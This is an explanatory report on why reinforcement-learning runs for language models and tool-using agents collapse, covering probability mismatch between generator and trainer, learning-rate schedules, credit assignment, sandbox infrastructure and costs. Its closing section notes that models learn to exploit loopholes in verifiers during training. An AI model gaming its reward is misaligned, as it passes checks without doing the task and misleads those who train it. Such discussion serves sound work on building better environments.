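Many runs improve for a few hundred steps and then get worse, and sometimes the model loses nearly everything it could do at the start. One cause is a small mismatch between the program that generates rollouts and the program that trains on them. Large updates make the damage build up faster. Training agents brings further problems because one reward at the end has to guide dozens of tool calls. A small team can prevent most collapses in short runs with existing methods, but some default settings that suit maths problems make agent training less stable.

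### Warning signs

*ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on several agent tasks. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, SAPO and CISPO at first improved faster than plain GRPO, so anyone watching only the success rate would have picked them as the best runs. Around step 130, both collapsed. The gradient norm, which measures how steeply each batch's loss changes with the model's weights, rose sharply. So did the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The share of correctly formatted actions fell, and so did the success rate.

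Response length can give earlier warning. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems. Around step 110, its average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to more than 3,000 within a few steps. Accuracy on separate test problems collapsed near step 300. The gradient norm also climbed, though it would normally shrink as a model fits its training data. Answers also get longer when a model is learning to reason, so a surge is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

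Many operators also watch entropy, which measures how varied the model's token choices are. If it falls too far, the attempts at a task become nearly identical and give the model nothing to learn from. Entropy seems to be a weaker clue than the others. When Wang and colleagues sorted the rollouts from a collapsing run, entropy was less useful than the advantage for identifying which ones were pushing the model off course.

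Some failures hardly show on the usual charts. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a GRPO run in which the KL divergence between successive versions of the model stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40.

The reward can also be misleading. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that got steadily better at its training problems while it stopped using its tools. In another run, a larger model kept calling tools at about the same rate, but fewer of the calls worked. Its accuracy on test problems rose, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. Counting tool calls would not have revealed this problem, so the operator also needs to track how many calls run successfully.

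### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

The generator and the trainer hold the same weights but compute slightly different probabilities from them, which researchers call training-inference mismatch. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. The generator writes one token at a time and the trainer processes the whole transcript at once, so they add the same numbers in different orders. They also often run different code.

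Most of the differences are tiny. Zhong and colleagues compared the log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities) that the two programs gave to the words of one sentence written by Qwen3-8B. The values nearly matched for most words, but after "The problem states", the most probable continuation was "that" in the generator and a colon and a line break in the trainer. In their training runs, the average difference was small, but the largest in a batch could reach 1.0, which means one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

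To test whether such differences can ruin a run on their own, they built VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. They then trained the same models with VeXact and with vLLM, a widely used generator, changing nothing else. In the first comparison, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters learned maths with a basic algorithm that makes one update per batch. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

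The second comparison trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters using GRPO on one machine with eight H100s. With VeXact, the reward stayed near 0.93. With vLLM, it fell to 0.40, partly recovered, and was close to zero after step 1,665. VeXact also did better in further runs with another dataset, a Llama model and different random seeds. This is strong evidence that mismatch alone can cause a collapse, at least in maths, the only subject tested.

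The GRPO runs also show that neither the trainer nor the generator is a safe source for the old probabilities in GRPO's clipping rule, which compares each token's new probability with its old one. If the trainer recalculates the old probabilities, the update relies on values that did not produce the rollout. The resulting error is larger for tokens with a negative advantage, so it biases the update. If the generator supplies them, the reward still drops to about 0.4, because a change that works in the trainer's arithmetic may not have the same effect in the generator's. In a short test on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction for their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

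### Why exact correction fails

Statisticians have an exact remedy for data that comes from the wrong distribution, called importance sampling. It multiplies each rollout's contribution by the trainer's probability of that rollout divided by the generator's. A rollout's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the differences in log-probability add up. If they are *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on up to *d*ₜ for the last token, then

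ratio = e^(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₜ)

Suppose the trainer's log-probability is 0.001 higher for every token, which makes each token's probability about 0.1% higher. Over a 10,000-token response, the ratio is e^10, or about 22,000, so this one response outweighs the rest of the batch. If the log-probability is 0.001 lower for every token instead, the ratio is about 0.00005 and the response counts for almost nothing. Random differences would mostly cancel out, so the danger comes from small differences that are all in the same direction.

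Totals of this size occur in practice. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) used a generator with 8-bit weights, whose log-probabilities differed from the trainer's by about 0.02 per token. The differences added up to 8.9 on long responses, a factor of about 7,300, even though responses were limited to 377 tokens. An agent rollout can be hundreds of times longer.

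Practical corrections therefore limit the ratio and accept some remaining error. Truncated importance sampling works on one token at a time and caps the weight, often at 2:

weight = min(trainer's probability / generator's probability, 2)

Masked importance sampling ignores a token altogether if its ratio exceeds the limit. Either method can also work on whole responses.

When Zhang and colleagues tried several of these corrections, most only delayed the collapse, and some of those runs ended up worse than the uncorrected one. Only token-level truncation prevented it. Zhong and colleagues got the best results by both truncating individual tokens and rejecting whole responses with too much accumulated mismatch, which kept training close to the VeXact run. But they could compare each version with a run free of mismatch, while a small team would have to find good limits by trial and error.

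### Higher precision and matching arithmetic

Another approach is to make the two programs agree more closely. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of numbers but rounds coarsely. FP16 is the same size but rounds more finely. According to Marek and Ryabinin, switching both programs to FP16 greatly reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. When Zhang and colleagues made the switch in their maths experiment, the run collapsed much as before. FP16 is worth trying because it takes little effort, but it doesn't reliably prevent collapse.

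VeXact goes further by matching the kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation on a GPU. It uses the trainer's own model code and keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. Fixing the order slows generation. Writing such kernels is specialist work, so an amateur would be unlikely to do it but could use matching kernels if a framework included them.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many parts. The generator and the training software may pick different parts for the same token, which creates a further mismatch. Training software can prevent this by reusing the generator's choices, or a beginner can start with a model that uses all its parameters for every token.

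### Drift and signal

Marek and Ryabinin, who work at Together AI, suggest why such small errors do so much harm. Suppose every attempt at a task earns a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, so the average update should be zero. The pushes towards the different possible tokens cancel out when the two programs agree, but any disagreement between them leaves an average update that isn't zero.

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, A and B, that earn the same reward. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.5, but the generator picks A 60% of the time, so training reinforces A more often than B. The average push on A's logit, the number that controls the model's preference for A, is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The trainer moves towards A and then passes its new weights to the generator. If the generator still picks A more often than the trainer's new probability by the same margin, the next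 update pushes the model further towards A.

In general, the average update at any point in a response has two parts:

average update = (average reward × average push) + covariance of reward and push

The first part, drift, depends on the average reward, regardless of which token earned it. The second part, the signal, connects particular tokens to higher or lower rewards. GRPO's advantages add up to zero over a group of rollouts, but this doesn't remove the drift, because the expected advantage is already positive partway through a promising attempt.

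Score centering subtracts the average push, which removes the drift and keeps the signal. In principle, this requires the generator's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which would take about 20 terabytes of storage for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens. Storing only the 128 most likely tokens at each position worked just as well and added less than 1% to the running time.

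The main experiment trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths while the generator used less and less precise arithmetic. With an 8-bit generator, the run stayed stable for 800 steps without correction. When the generator also stored its cache in four bits, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, but score centering and truncated importance sampling kept training stable and ended at 52% and 51% accuracy on the training problems. In the harshest setting, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling reached 12%, and every other method finished below 5%. These conditions were much worse than most users would choose, so the experiments are better evidence of why runs collapse than of how often they do.

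### Fixed errors and growing ones

Rollouts can also come from outdated weights, typically because generation and training run at the same time. Li, Zhou and Lan separated this error from the numerical one by also having the trainer compute probabilities with the generator's old weights. These probabilities differ from the generator's only because of numerical error, and from the trainer's current ones only because the weights have since been updated.

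They trained small Qwen3 models on the Countdown number puzzle for 40 steps, three times with each setting. The numerical error stayed at about 0.02 per token throughout. The error from old weights grew with every update, and on the smaller model it added about 0.7 per step to a response's total error. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy on 64 test puzzles after training. Its accuracy before training was 8.2%. In the last column, the generator kept its starting weights for the whole run.

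| Correction | 8-bit generator | Generator with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| No mismatch, for comparison | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Either correction handled the numerical error well, but neither fully made up for old weights. The best remedy is to replace them. With the larger model, Li, Zhou and Lan copied fresh weights to the generator whenever uneven weighting reduced the batch's effective size to less than half its actual size. Each run needed only one copy in 40 steps, and accuracy averaged 51.9%, compared with 57.6% without mismatch. Without this copying, two of the three runs collapsed. The KL divergence looked normal in those runs because the researchers measured it on text from the old generator, and the problem was in text that the generator no longer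 produced.

A small team can mostly avoid this kind of error by having generation and training take turns on the same GPUs, so that the generator gets new weights at every step.

### Is the learning rate the real cause?

Zhang and colleagues disagree with the usual view that mismatch is a fixed flaw in the software. In their runs, mismatch and gradient noise grew together, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch small for much longer. They suspect that large updates move the model's weights to values where rounding errors matter more.

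They support this mathematically. Halving the learning rate roughly halves the useful progress from each step but cuts the harm from noise to a quarter, because that harm grows with the square of the rate. They also derive an upper limit on the error in the update. This limit grows with the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises it ninefold, which may explain why a surge in length comes before a collapse.

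Their remedy is to keep the normal learning rate at first, then halve it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. They set the interval to about 1.8 times the step number of the length surge. For the four-billion-parameter model, whose surge came near step 110, intervals of 125 and 204 steps worked, but the run still collapsed with an interval of 250. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the surge came near step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked best. The schedule also stabilized the FP16 run and one with masked importance sampling.

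The factor of 1.8 comes from two models and one set of maths problems, so other projects shouldn't rely on it. The case for smaller updates is stronger and is consistent with the other results. Removing the mismatch prevented collapse in the 30-billion-parameter comparison with no change to the learning rate, while in these runs a lower learning rate was enough even though the mismatch remained. Both results make sense if a small bias at one step increases the bias at the next, because that effect is weaker when either the bias or the step is smaller.

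The numerical error may not stay constant. It did in the October experiments, but those lasted only 40 steps, while the growth that Zhang and colleagues saw took hundreds. The learning rate is easier for a small team to change, since doing so needs no new code.

### When a model stops forming tool calls

Agents can collapse in a way that maths models cannot. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained two small Qwen models on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a test of tool use over several turns. Special markers show where a tool call begins and ends, and another marker ends the model's turn. Training made some of these markers too likely, and they began to appear in ordinary sentences where they didn't belong. Eventually the older model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, opened a tool call and ended its turn without writing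 anything in the call.

The collapsed model could still use tools. On ACEBench, a separate benchmark, it scored zero when it had to use the tool-call format from its training. With ACEBench's own format, it scored 24.75%, almost the same as its 26% before training. The collapse had ruined one way of writing tool calls but left most of the model's ability to use tools intact. An operator who saw only the zeros might wrongly conclude that the model was too small for the job.

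Hao and colleagues then tested whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could prevent this. The table gives average scores on BFCL-V3 tasks they had kept out of training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0% | 1.5% |
| SFT only | 16.75% | 20% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 17.25% | 0% |
| Correct transcripts mixed in with the rollouts | 1.5% | 0% |
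| Reinforcement learning alternating with SFT on failed tasks | 20% | 23.25% |
| The same, plus SFT on written reviews of the rollouts | 25.75% | 19.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning kept the older model stable, but the reinforcement learning then added only half a point. The newer model still collapsed to zero. Before collapsing, it performed much better than it did with reinforcement learning alone, so a team that saved its weights regularly would still have had a useful version. Among the methods that included reinforcement learning, only alternating it with supervised fine-tuning improved both models.

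However, SFT made the models less flexible. After SFT, with or without reinforcement learning, the older model scored zero on ACEBench in the unfamiliar format. Alternating training did less damage but still cut the score from 26% to 12% or lower. A developer can accept this if the agent will only run in one fixed harness, but a general agent would need training data in several formats.

### Giving credit to the right turn

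GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole rollout, so it discourages a good tool call if the model makes an arithmetic mistake three turns later. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* works out when this trains a model to avoid its tools.

Suppose a correct rollout has two turns with 25 tool-call tokens in each, and an incorrect one has four turns with 40 in each. The version of GRPO in this study balances the advantages over turns, so each token gets +1.414 in the correct rollout and −0.707 in the incorrect one. The tool-call tokens then receive

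50 × 1.414 − 160 × 0.707 = −42

overall, and the update makes tool calls less likely. The sign depends only on which rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn, so the total can be negative even when most attempts succeed. Models also tend to try again after a failed call, which makes unsuccessful rollouts longer and gives them more weight. In 73.6% of the batches examined, weighting by length turned a positive total into a negative one.

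The proposed fix raises the advantages of tool-call tokens until their average for each task is no longer negative. It also compares attempts that used tools with attempts that didn't, and keeps training the model on tool calls from earlier successful attempts. Average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 28.6% to 33.2% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 39.9% to 43.5% for one with three billion. Removing any one part of the fix lowered average accuracy by about three points. Training used four A800 GPUs, which a small team could rent.

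*RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem more thoroughly. It returns to a given turn, generates several continuations from that point and compares the results. Every continuation shares the same earlier events, so those events can't explain the differences. The method trains the last turn first and works backwards, and it did 21.5% better than methods that score whole rollouts. However, it needs many extra rollouts and an environment that can restart from any turn.

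*RTPO* also identifies a mistake that is easy to make when a harness shortens or summarises old messages before calling the model, as many do. If the trainer uses the full transcript, it calculates probabilities for a prompt the model never received. A fairly easy fix is to save the exact input at every turn.

### Comparing methods on agent tasks

Wang and colleagues first had to make plain GRPO work reliably on ALFWorld. Fine-tuning the model on successful rollouts raised its success rate by 20.7 points. A penalty for badly formatted actions added 7.3 points, and a KL penalty for moving too far from the reference model added 18.1. They then changed one part of the algorithm at a time and tuned each version's settings until training was stable or they had tried the alternatives. Sokoban, the other task in the table, is a box-pushing puzzle.

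| Method | Difference from GRPO | ALFWorld | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 62% | 84% |
| SAPO | Softer clipping | 25% | 30% |
| CISPO | Clipped tokens keep some influence | 54% | 26% |
| GSPO | Clips by the average change over a response | 79% | 82% |
| GiGPO | Also compares actions taken from the same situation | 81% | 83% |
| GRPO with filtering | Discards groups with identical outcomes | 50% | 82% |
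| SAMPO | Combines GSPO, GiGPO and filtering | 93% | 89% |

SAPO and CISPO both collapsed because they kept learning from failed attempts that the model had already become much less likely to repeat, which pushed the probabilities of those attempts down further and further. Ignoring such attempts raised SAPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 25% to 77% and CISPO's from 54% to 79%. A stronger KL penalty helped SAPO but made CISPO worse.

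GSPO avoids the enormous ratio by dividing the total change in log-probability by the number of tokens, so a change of 0.001 per token stays at 0.001 however long the response is. Still, the three preparatory steps added 46 points on ALFWorld, while changing from GRPO to GSPO added 16 and SAMPO added 30. On Sokoban, most stable methods did about as well as plain GRPO. An amateur with limited time should get the starting model and the action format right before trying new algorithms.

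### What comes ready-made and what needs judgement

Short runs often stay stable with little protection. Marek and Ryabinin had trouble finding ordinary conditions bad enough to separate the leading methods within a few GPU-hours, so they deliberately made the mismatch worse. They also report conflicting results from earlier teams. One found 8-bit generation stable with only a token-level correction, while Microsoft's AI team had runs diverge at higher precision despite efforts to keep the mismatch small. Both results make sense if drift builds up slowly. Hugging Face's four-agent recipe lasts 75 updates and tsnewnami's search agent had trained for 264 steps, so many hobby projects probably finish before numerical drift does serious harm, though a run as long as Tmax's 500 steps is at greater risk.

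The frameworks already include much of the numerical protection against collapse. Clipping is part of GRPO. TRL and Together AI handle mismatch by default, and rLLM saves the exact tokens an agent's model produced. A beginner can benefit from this without understanding the mathematics.

Other defaults are worth checking when the model is an agent. By default, TRL leaves out the KL penalty, which added 18 points on ALFWorld. prime-rl filters tasks by difficulty, and a related kind of filtering cut plain GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 62% to 50%. Early in training, whole groups often failed because of bad formatting, and the filter threw away the rollouts that would have taught the model to fix it. Whatever framework it uses, a team still has to decide whether a model needs fine-tuning first, how far to lower the learning rate and whether a surge in length is a good sign. A framework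 also can't make up for an overcomplicated reward, which caused Austin's collapses.

The most useful precautions take little expertise. A team can save the weights often, read some rollouts, and regularly test the current model on tasks it hasn't trained on. If the test score falls, the team can go back to the last good version and continue with a lower learning rate. A collapse then wastes only some hours of GPU time. Getting a model to keep improving for thousands of steps is much harder and requires controlled comparisons that few small teams can afford.

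## What must be built to run many tool-using rollouts at once?

Some training runs that seem to collapse because of the learning algorithm actually collapse because of a faulty sandbox system. Ivison and colleagues often saw Tmax runs collapse after 300 steps, and found that a more reliable sandbox system could let them train smoothly to 1,000 steps. A team training an agent needs software that runs dozens or hundreds of sandboxes at once, records exactly which tokens the model wrote, and distinguishes the agent's mistakes from infrastructure faults. Most of this is ordinary software engineering. The worst faults let training continue with wrong data.

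### One rollout from start to finish

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix bugs in real code bases and timed 3,699 of its rollouts.

| Stage | Median | Mean | Slowest 1% took at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the sandbox | 8 s | 22 s | 275 s |
| Starting the harness | 4 s | 4 s | 8 s |
| Agent at work | 708 s | 841 s | 2,801 s |
| Scoring | 4 s | 36 s | 929 s |
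| Whole rollout, including other delays | 770 s | 920 s | 3,189 s |

A rollout begins when the system starts a sandbox from an image, a saved copy of the software and files that the task needs. The most common fault at this stage is a slow or failed start, because every training step sends a burst of requests. According to *Sandman* (2026), which describes Amazon's sandbox service, such bursts can overload the network setup even when enough machines are free. A sandbox may also start after the program that requested it has stopped waiting, and then it takes up capacity without being used. On the reward chart, failed starts can look like a collapse. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the reward on test tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150 even though the model was fine. The task setup was failing, and only 60 of 172 rollouts had reached scoring.

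Next, the harness sends the instructions to the model, and a parser looks for a tool call in the reply. Model families write tool calls in different formats, so the most common fault is using a parser for the wrong format. This happened in another of Du and colleagues' runs, where all 1,024 rollouts ended after a single turn. Someone looking only at the rewards might have thought the tasks were too hard.

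The sandbox then runs the command, which may never finish if it starts a server or waits for someone to type. Tmax stops any shell command after 120 seconds. A command can also leave other processes running. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and two universities, describes a sandbox service that stops all of them together. A sandbox may also behave differently from a normal Linux machine, so a correct command can fail and the agent loses the reward. The engineers behind Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, at first relied on an isolation program called gVisor, but a growing share of their more complex tasks ran into missing Linux features and subtle bugs (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

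The harness adds the command's output to the transcript and calls the model again, repeating this until the agent finishes or reaches a limit. *Li²SAO* (2026), for example, allows 300 turns and one hour. The usual mistake is to set a limit that suits the starting model but not the trained one. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the average rollout grew during training from 47 turns to 83 and from about 43,500 tokens to 90,900. Limits that few rollouts reached at first could cut off many later, which would show up as a growing number of unfinished attempts.

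When the agent stops, the verifier checks the result. Scoring usually takes a few seconds, but it can hang or fail if the tests download something from the internet. Du and colleagues put everything the tests needed into the image to avoid this. Scoring the same finished work twice is an easy way to find an unreliable verifier.

Finally, the system deletes the sandbox. If the program that controls a sandbox crashes first, the sandbox may never be deleted, and abandoned sandboxes can pile up, slowing the start of new ones and raising the bill. Peng and colleagues' service removes a sandbox when its owner stops sending a regular signal. In a test, the service created 1,000 sandboxes, ran four commands in each and deleted them all within 26 seconds, without a failure.

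### The wrong tokens

Most harnesses exchange text with the model and don't keep the exact tokens it generated. In an example from NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, a model writes "Skinny" as "Ski" and "nny". When the software later turns the text back into tokens, it may get "Skin" and "ny", or one token for the whole word. The trainer then adjusts the probabilities of tokens that the model never chose.

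Tool calls add another source of error, because the parser turns each call into a structured object and the software later turns it back into text, perhaps with different spacing. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* warns that some parsers also repair mistakes in the call's format, so training never discourages those mistakes. The usual token-by-token corrections for off-policy data can't fix these changes, because the original and rebuilt token sequences may not line up. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes the symptoms as occasional unexplained spikes in the loss and, eventually, an error about mismatched sizes.

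Hugging Face recommends never turning decoded text back into tokens. The system keeps one running list of tokens for each rollout. It decodes the model's latest reply only to see which tool to run, then adds the tokens of the tool's output to the list. vLLM 0.10.2 and later can return the exact tokens along with the text if the user turns on one setting, and rLLM's gateway records them automatically.

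The running list also prevents training on tool output, because the system can label each piece as model or tool text when adding it. A program that converts the whole conversation at the end has to find those boundaries again, using rules that differ between model families. If it gets one wrong, the update will include tool output and nothing will crash. A developer can catch this by printing, for a few rollouts, only the text that the update will act on.

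### Missing reasoning

A chat template turns a list of messages into the text a model reads. For the running list to work, adding a tool result must leave all the earlier text unchanged. Hugging Face tested this in 19 model families with a 12-line program, and only the original Qwen3, which is popular with hobbyists, failed. Its template puts an empty reasoning section before the latest tool call, then removes that section once the tool result arrives. Changing one line of the template fixes this.

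Some chat templates remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns. The model wrote its tool call after reading that reasoning, but the trainer may calculate the call's probability from a transcript without it. NVIDIA advises turning this removal off. Ivison and colleagues edited Qwen's template to keep the reasoning, partly because agents tend to perform better when they can still read it.

Harnesses that summarise long histories cause the same problem, and there is no complete remedy yet. Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last summary as part of the prompt and training only on what follows. This is correct but wasteful, because it may leave only a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

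### Timeouts that count as failures

Suppose an agent solves a task in all eight attempts, but two sandboxes stall and the system gives those attempts a reward of 0. Every attempt should have an advantage of 0, since all eight succeeded. Instead, the two stalled attempts get an advantage of −1.73 and the other six get +0.58, so the update discourages two correct solutions.

Du and colleagues exclude rollouts that end in a timeout or a failed setup. They keep rollouts that reach the limit on turns or tokens, because reaching either limit is the agent's own failure. They excluded 2.4% of rollouts with one harness, 6.4% with another and 7.1% with a third, although all three used the same sandboxes. But a timeout may come from a slow machine or from an agent that started an endless calculation, and if the system excludes every timeout, the agent never learns to avoid such calculations.

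Wu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter travel planner whose tool calls each had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. They found that the planner could tolerate failure rates of up to 5% during training, but not 10%. The model trained at the 10% rate scored lower on every measure, even with working tools during testing.

These rates apply to each call, so longer rollouts are more likely to have at least one failure. The example transcripts that Wu and colleagues used for fine-tuning averaged 9.2 tool calls. At that length, a 5% failure rate affects 38% of rollouts, and a 10% rate affects 62%. With 64 calls, a 1% rate would affect 47%. The failures in this experiment were also easy to handle, because the model got a clear error message and could try something else. It can't do that when a sandbox stalls or a verifier breaks, so 5% isn't a safe limit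 for every kind of fault.

### Waiting for the slowest rollout

In synchronous training, the update starts only when every rollout in the batch has finished. If rollouts average five minutes and the slowest takes 30, each rollout slot is busy for an average of five minutes out of 30, so about 83% of the generation capacity is idle.

*Pacemaker* (2026) reports a case in which seven of a task's eight rollouts finished within 148 seconds and the eighth took 470, so the group used at most about 40% of its capacity. Larger batches make such delays more likely. If 1% of rollouts are very slow, a group of eight has an 8% chance of containing at least one, but a batch of 256 has a 92% chance. When Du and colleagues ran rollouts in synchronous batches to select their training tasks, the typical delay between batches was 39 minutes and the longest was more than two hours.

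In asynchronous training, new rollouts start as soon as others finish, and generation continues while the trainer updates the model. A queue holds the finished rollouts until the trainer uses them. In the simplest version in Hugging Face's survey of training libraries, generation runs one batch ahead. A longer queue keeps the GPUs busier, but its rollouts come from older versions of the model. Some systems load new weights partway through a rollout. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout* explains that a single rollout can then contain tokens from both the old and the new model. The corrections for off-policy data reduce the harm from stale rollouts but don't remove it.

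Du and colleagues found that synchronous training completed three steps in 7.5 hours, while asynchronous training completed seven. The asynchronous run had faster training hardware. After correcting for this, they estimated 1.9 hours per synchronous step and one hour per asynchronous step.

Ordinary asynchronous training needs separate GPUs for generation and updates. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) notes that a small team may not be able to afford this. Its alternative lets both jobs share the same GPUs without waiting for the slowest rollout, and runs about twice as fast as synchronous training.

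Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ThunderSync*, avoid stale data altogether. A rollout's advantage depends on the rest of its group, but its gradient doesn't, so the trainer can calculate the gradient as soon as the rollout ends. It keeps two running totals, one of the gradients and one of each gradient multiplied by its reward. When the last reward in a group of *m* rollouts arrives, the trainer combines them:

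group update = (total of reward × gradient − group mean × total of gradients) / (*m* × group standard deviation)

The result is the same as in synchronous GRPO, but most of the work is already done when the slowest rollout finishes. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight GPUs, this method took 121 GPU-hours to reach a score on bug-fixing tasks that synchronous training took 234 GPU-hours to reach. After 128 GPU-hours, it scored 1.3 to 2.5 points higher than training on rollouts one update old. It still has to wait for the slowest rollout, so it helps most when generation and updates take about equally long.

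Generation often takes much longer. In an experiment that *PEARL* (2026) describes, rollouts took up 81.8% of the running time for an eight-billion-parameter model, even with four times as many GPUs for generation as for training. Several recent systems therefore speed up the rollouts themselves:

- *BunshinRL* (2026) reuses the results of tool calls that earlier rollouts made from the same starting point, and runs the likely next command while the model is still writing.
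- *Prorsa* (2026) uses different GPUs for reading the transcript and for writing new tokens, which makes rollouts between 1.11 and 4.05 times as fast.
- *InfiX-V1* (2026) pauses slow rollouts, along with their time limits, and resumes them after the update.

An amateur is unlikely to build any of these but could use them once a framework includes them. Until then, the easiest way to shorten the wait is to choose shorter tasks or allow fewer turns.

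### What a Tmax run costs

Tmax trains a general command-line agent using at least 256 rollouts per step, each with up to 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens. Ivison and colleagues used eight H100 nodes, two for training and six for generation, and a run typically took one to two days. A node usually has eight GPUs, so a run would use 64 GPUs and cost between $2,900 and $5,800 at the rate tsnewnami paid.

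Ivison and colleagues estimate that renting sandboxes from Daytona, a commercial provider, for one run of the nine-billion-parameter model would cost another $3,150, so the sandboxes could cost about as much as the GPUs. The total is high only because a 500-step run needs at least 128,000 rollouts. Each sandbox would therefore cost no more than 2.5 cents.

To avoid this expense during development, they built their own system with Apptainer, a container program that works without administrator rights. It couldn't run every task, so they left out four of the 100 tasks in Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier companion benchmark, and one of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They also dropped 509 training tasks from another team's dataset because a small utility in those images was incompatible with their harness. They went back to Daytona for results that others could reproduce. Installations ran faster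 there, which had changed the scores.

Peng and colleagues compared the cost of 128 sandboxes, each with two virtual processor cores and 8 GB of memory, over 240 hours.

| Option | Per sandbox-hour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Modal | $0.335 | $10,305 |
| Daytona or E2B | $0.230 | $7,078 |
| Orchard on ordinary cloud machines | $0.109 | $3,362 |
| Orchard on spare cloud capacity | $0.022 | $673 |

Orchard is their own software. The last two prices don't include the work of running it on a Kubernetes cluster. The cloud company can also take back spare capacity at any time, which would interrupt the rollouts running on it.

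A small project costs far less. The 100-step Tinker run described earlier has 6,400 rollouts. If each one needed a sandbox for five minutes, the sandboxes would cost about $123 at Daytona's rate, on top of $155 for training Qwen3.5-9B. Only a small number of sandboxes can run at once at home. Sixteen of this size need 32 virtual cores and 128 GB of memory, while 256, the most that Orca-Agent ran at once, would need 512 cores and 2 TB. Simple tasks need less, and *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reduces the overhead by not using containers.

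### What a Tmax run achieves

Ivison and colleagues used the same method on models of several sizes. The table shows their scores before and after reinforcement learning. The last model had supervised fine-tuning first, and its "before" scores were measured after that fine-tuning.

| Starting model | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.1% → 18.2% | 1.9% → 5.3% |
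| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.6% → 54.3% | 15.5% → 24.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.4% → 65.6% | 20.5% → 29.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 74.2% → 77.4% | 43.6% → 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 9.1% → 17.8% | 5.3% → 6.4% |

The Terminal-Bench 2.1 results are a better guide than the Lite scores, because the researchers used the Lite scores to choose which saved version of each model to report. On version 2.1, the four- and nine-billion-parameter models made large gains, but the changes for the 27-billion-parameter model and the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B were within the margin of error. An amateur who spent the same money training the strongest model that would fit might see no measurable improvement.

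The nine-billion-parameter model also improved at tasks outside its training. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose from 46.2% to 55.3%. On Terminal-Bench Lite, it gained at least eight points with each of three harnesses it had not trained with. This is strong evidence that the training improved the model's general ability to use a terminal. But Ivison and colleagues warn that the cost and difficulty of running so many containers may still put such training out of reach for academic groups.

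### How much of this needs machine-learning knowledge?

A competent software engineer could build most of the sandbox system without knowing how a model learns. The work is storing images close to the machines that use them, setting time limits, retrying failed requests, deleting abandoned sandboxes and tracking spending. rLLM already supports Docker, Daytona and Modal, and can keep sandboxes ready in advance. An engineer would also think to count how often rollouts end for each reason, which would have exposed both faults that Du and colleagues found. A familiar test is to send a known correct solution and an empty one through the whole system and check that only the first earns a reward.

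Machine-learning knowledge matters where the system turns rollouts into training data. An engineer without it could miss that two transcripts with identical text can contain different tokens, or that a timeout is not always the model's failure. Someone has to know that training depends on the exact tokens, that the trainer must be given the same history as the model was, and that a few wrongly scored rollouts can reverse an update. Deciding how old a rollout may be also takes some understanding of off-policy data. Frameworks handle much of this as long as the user keeps to a supported model and harness. Mistakes are most likely when an amateur connects a custom harness that summarises its history, since no framework can yet make full use of such rollouts.

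## Why do homemade environments reward the wrong behaviour?

A verifier checks only what its author thought to check, which is usually less than the author wanted. During training, a loophole that the model first finds in one attempt in 50 can become its usual method. Even experts' environments contain many such faults. Beginners can find a good share of the faults in their own environments before training starts, but probably not all.

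### A bonus for using tools

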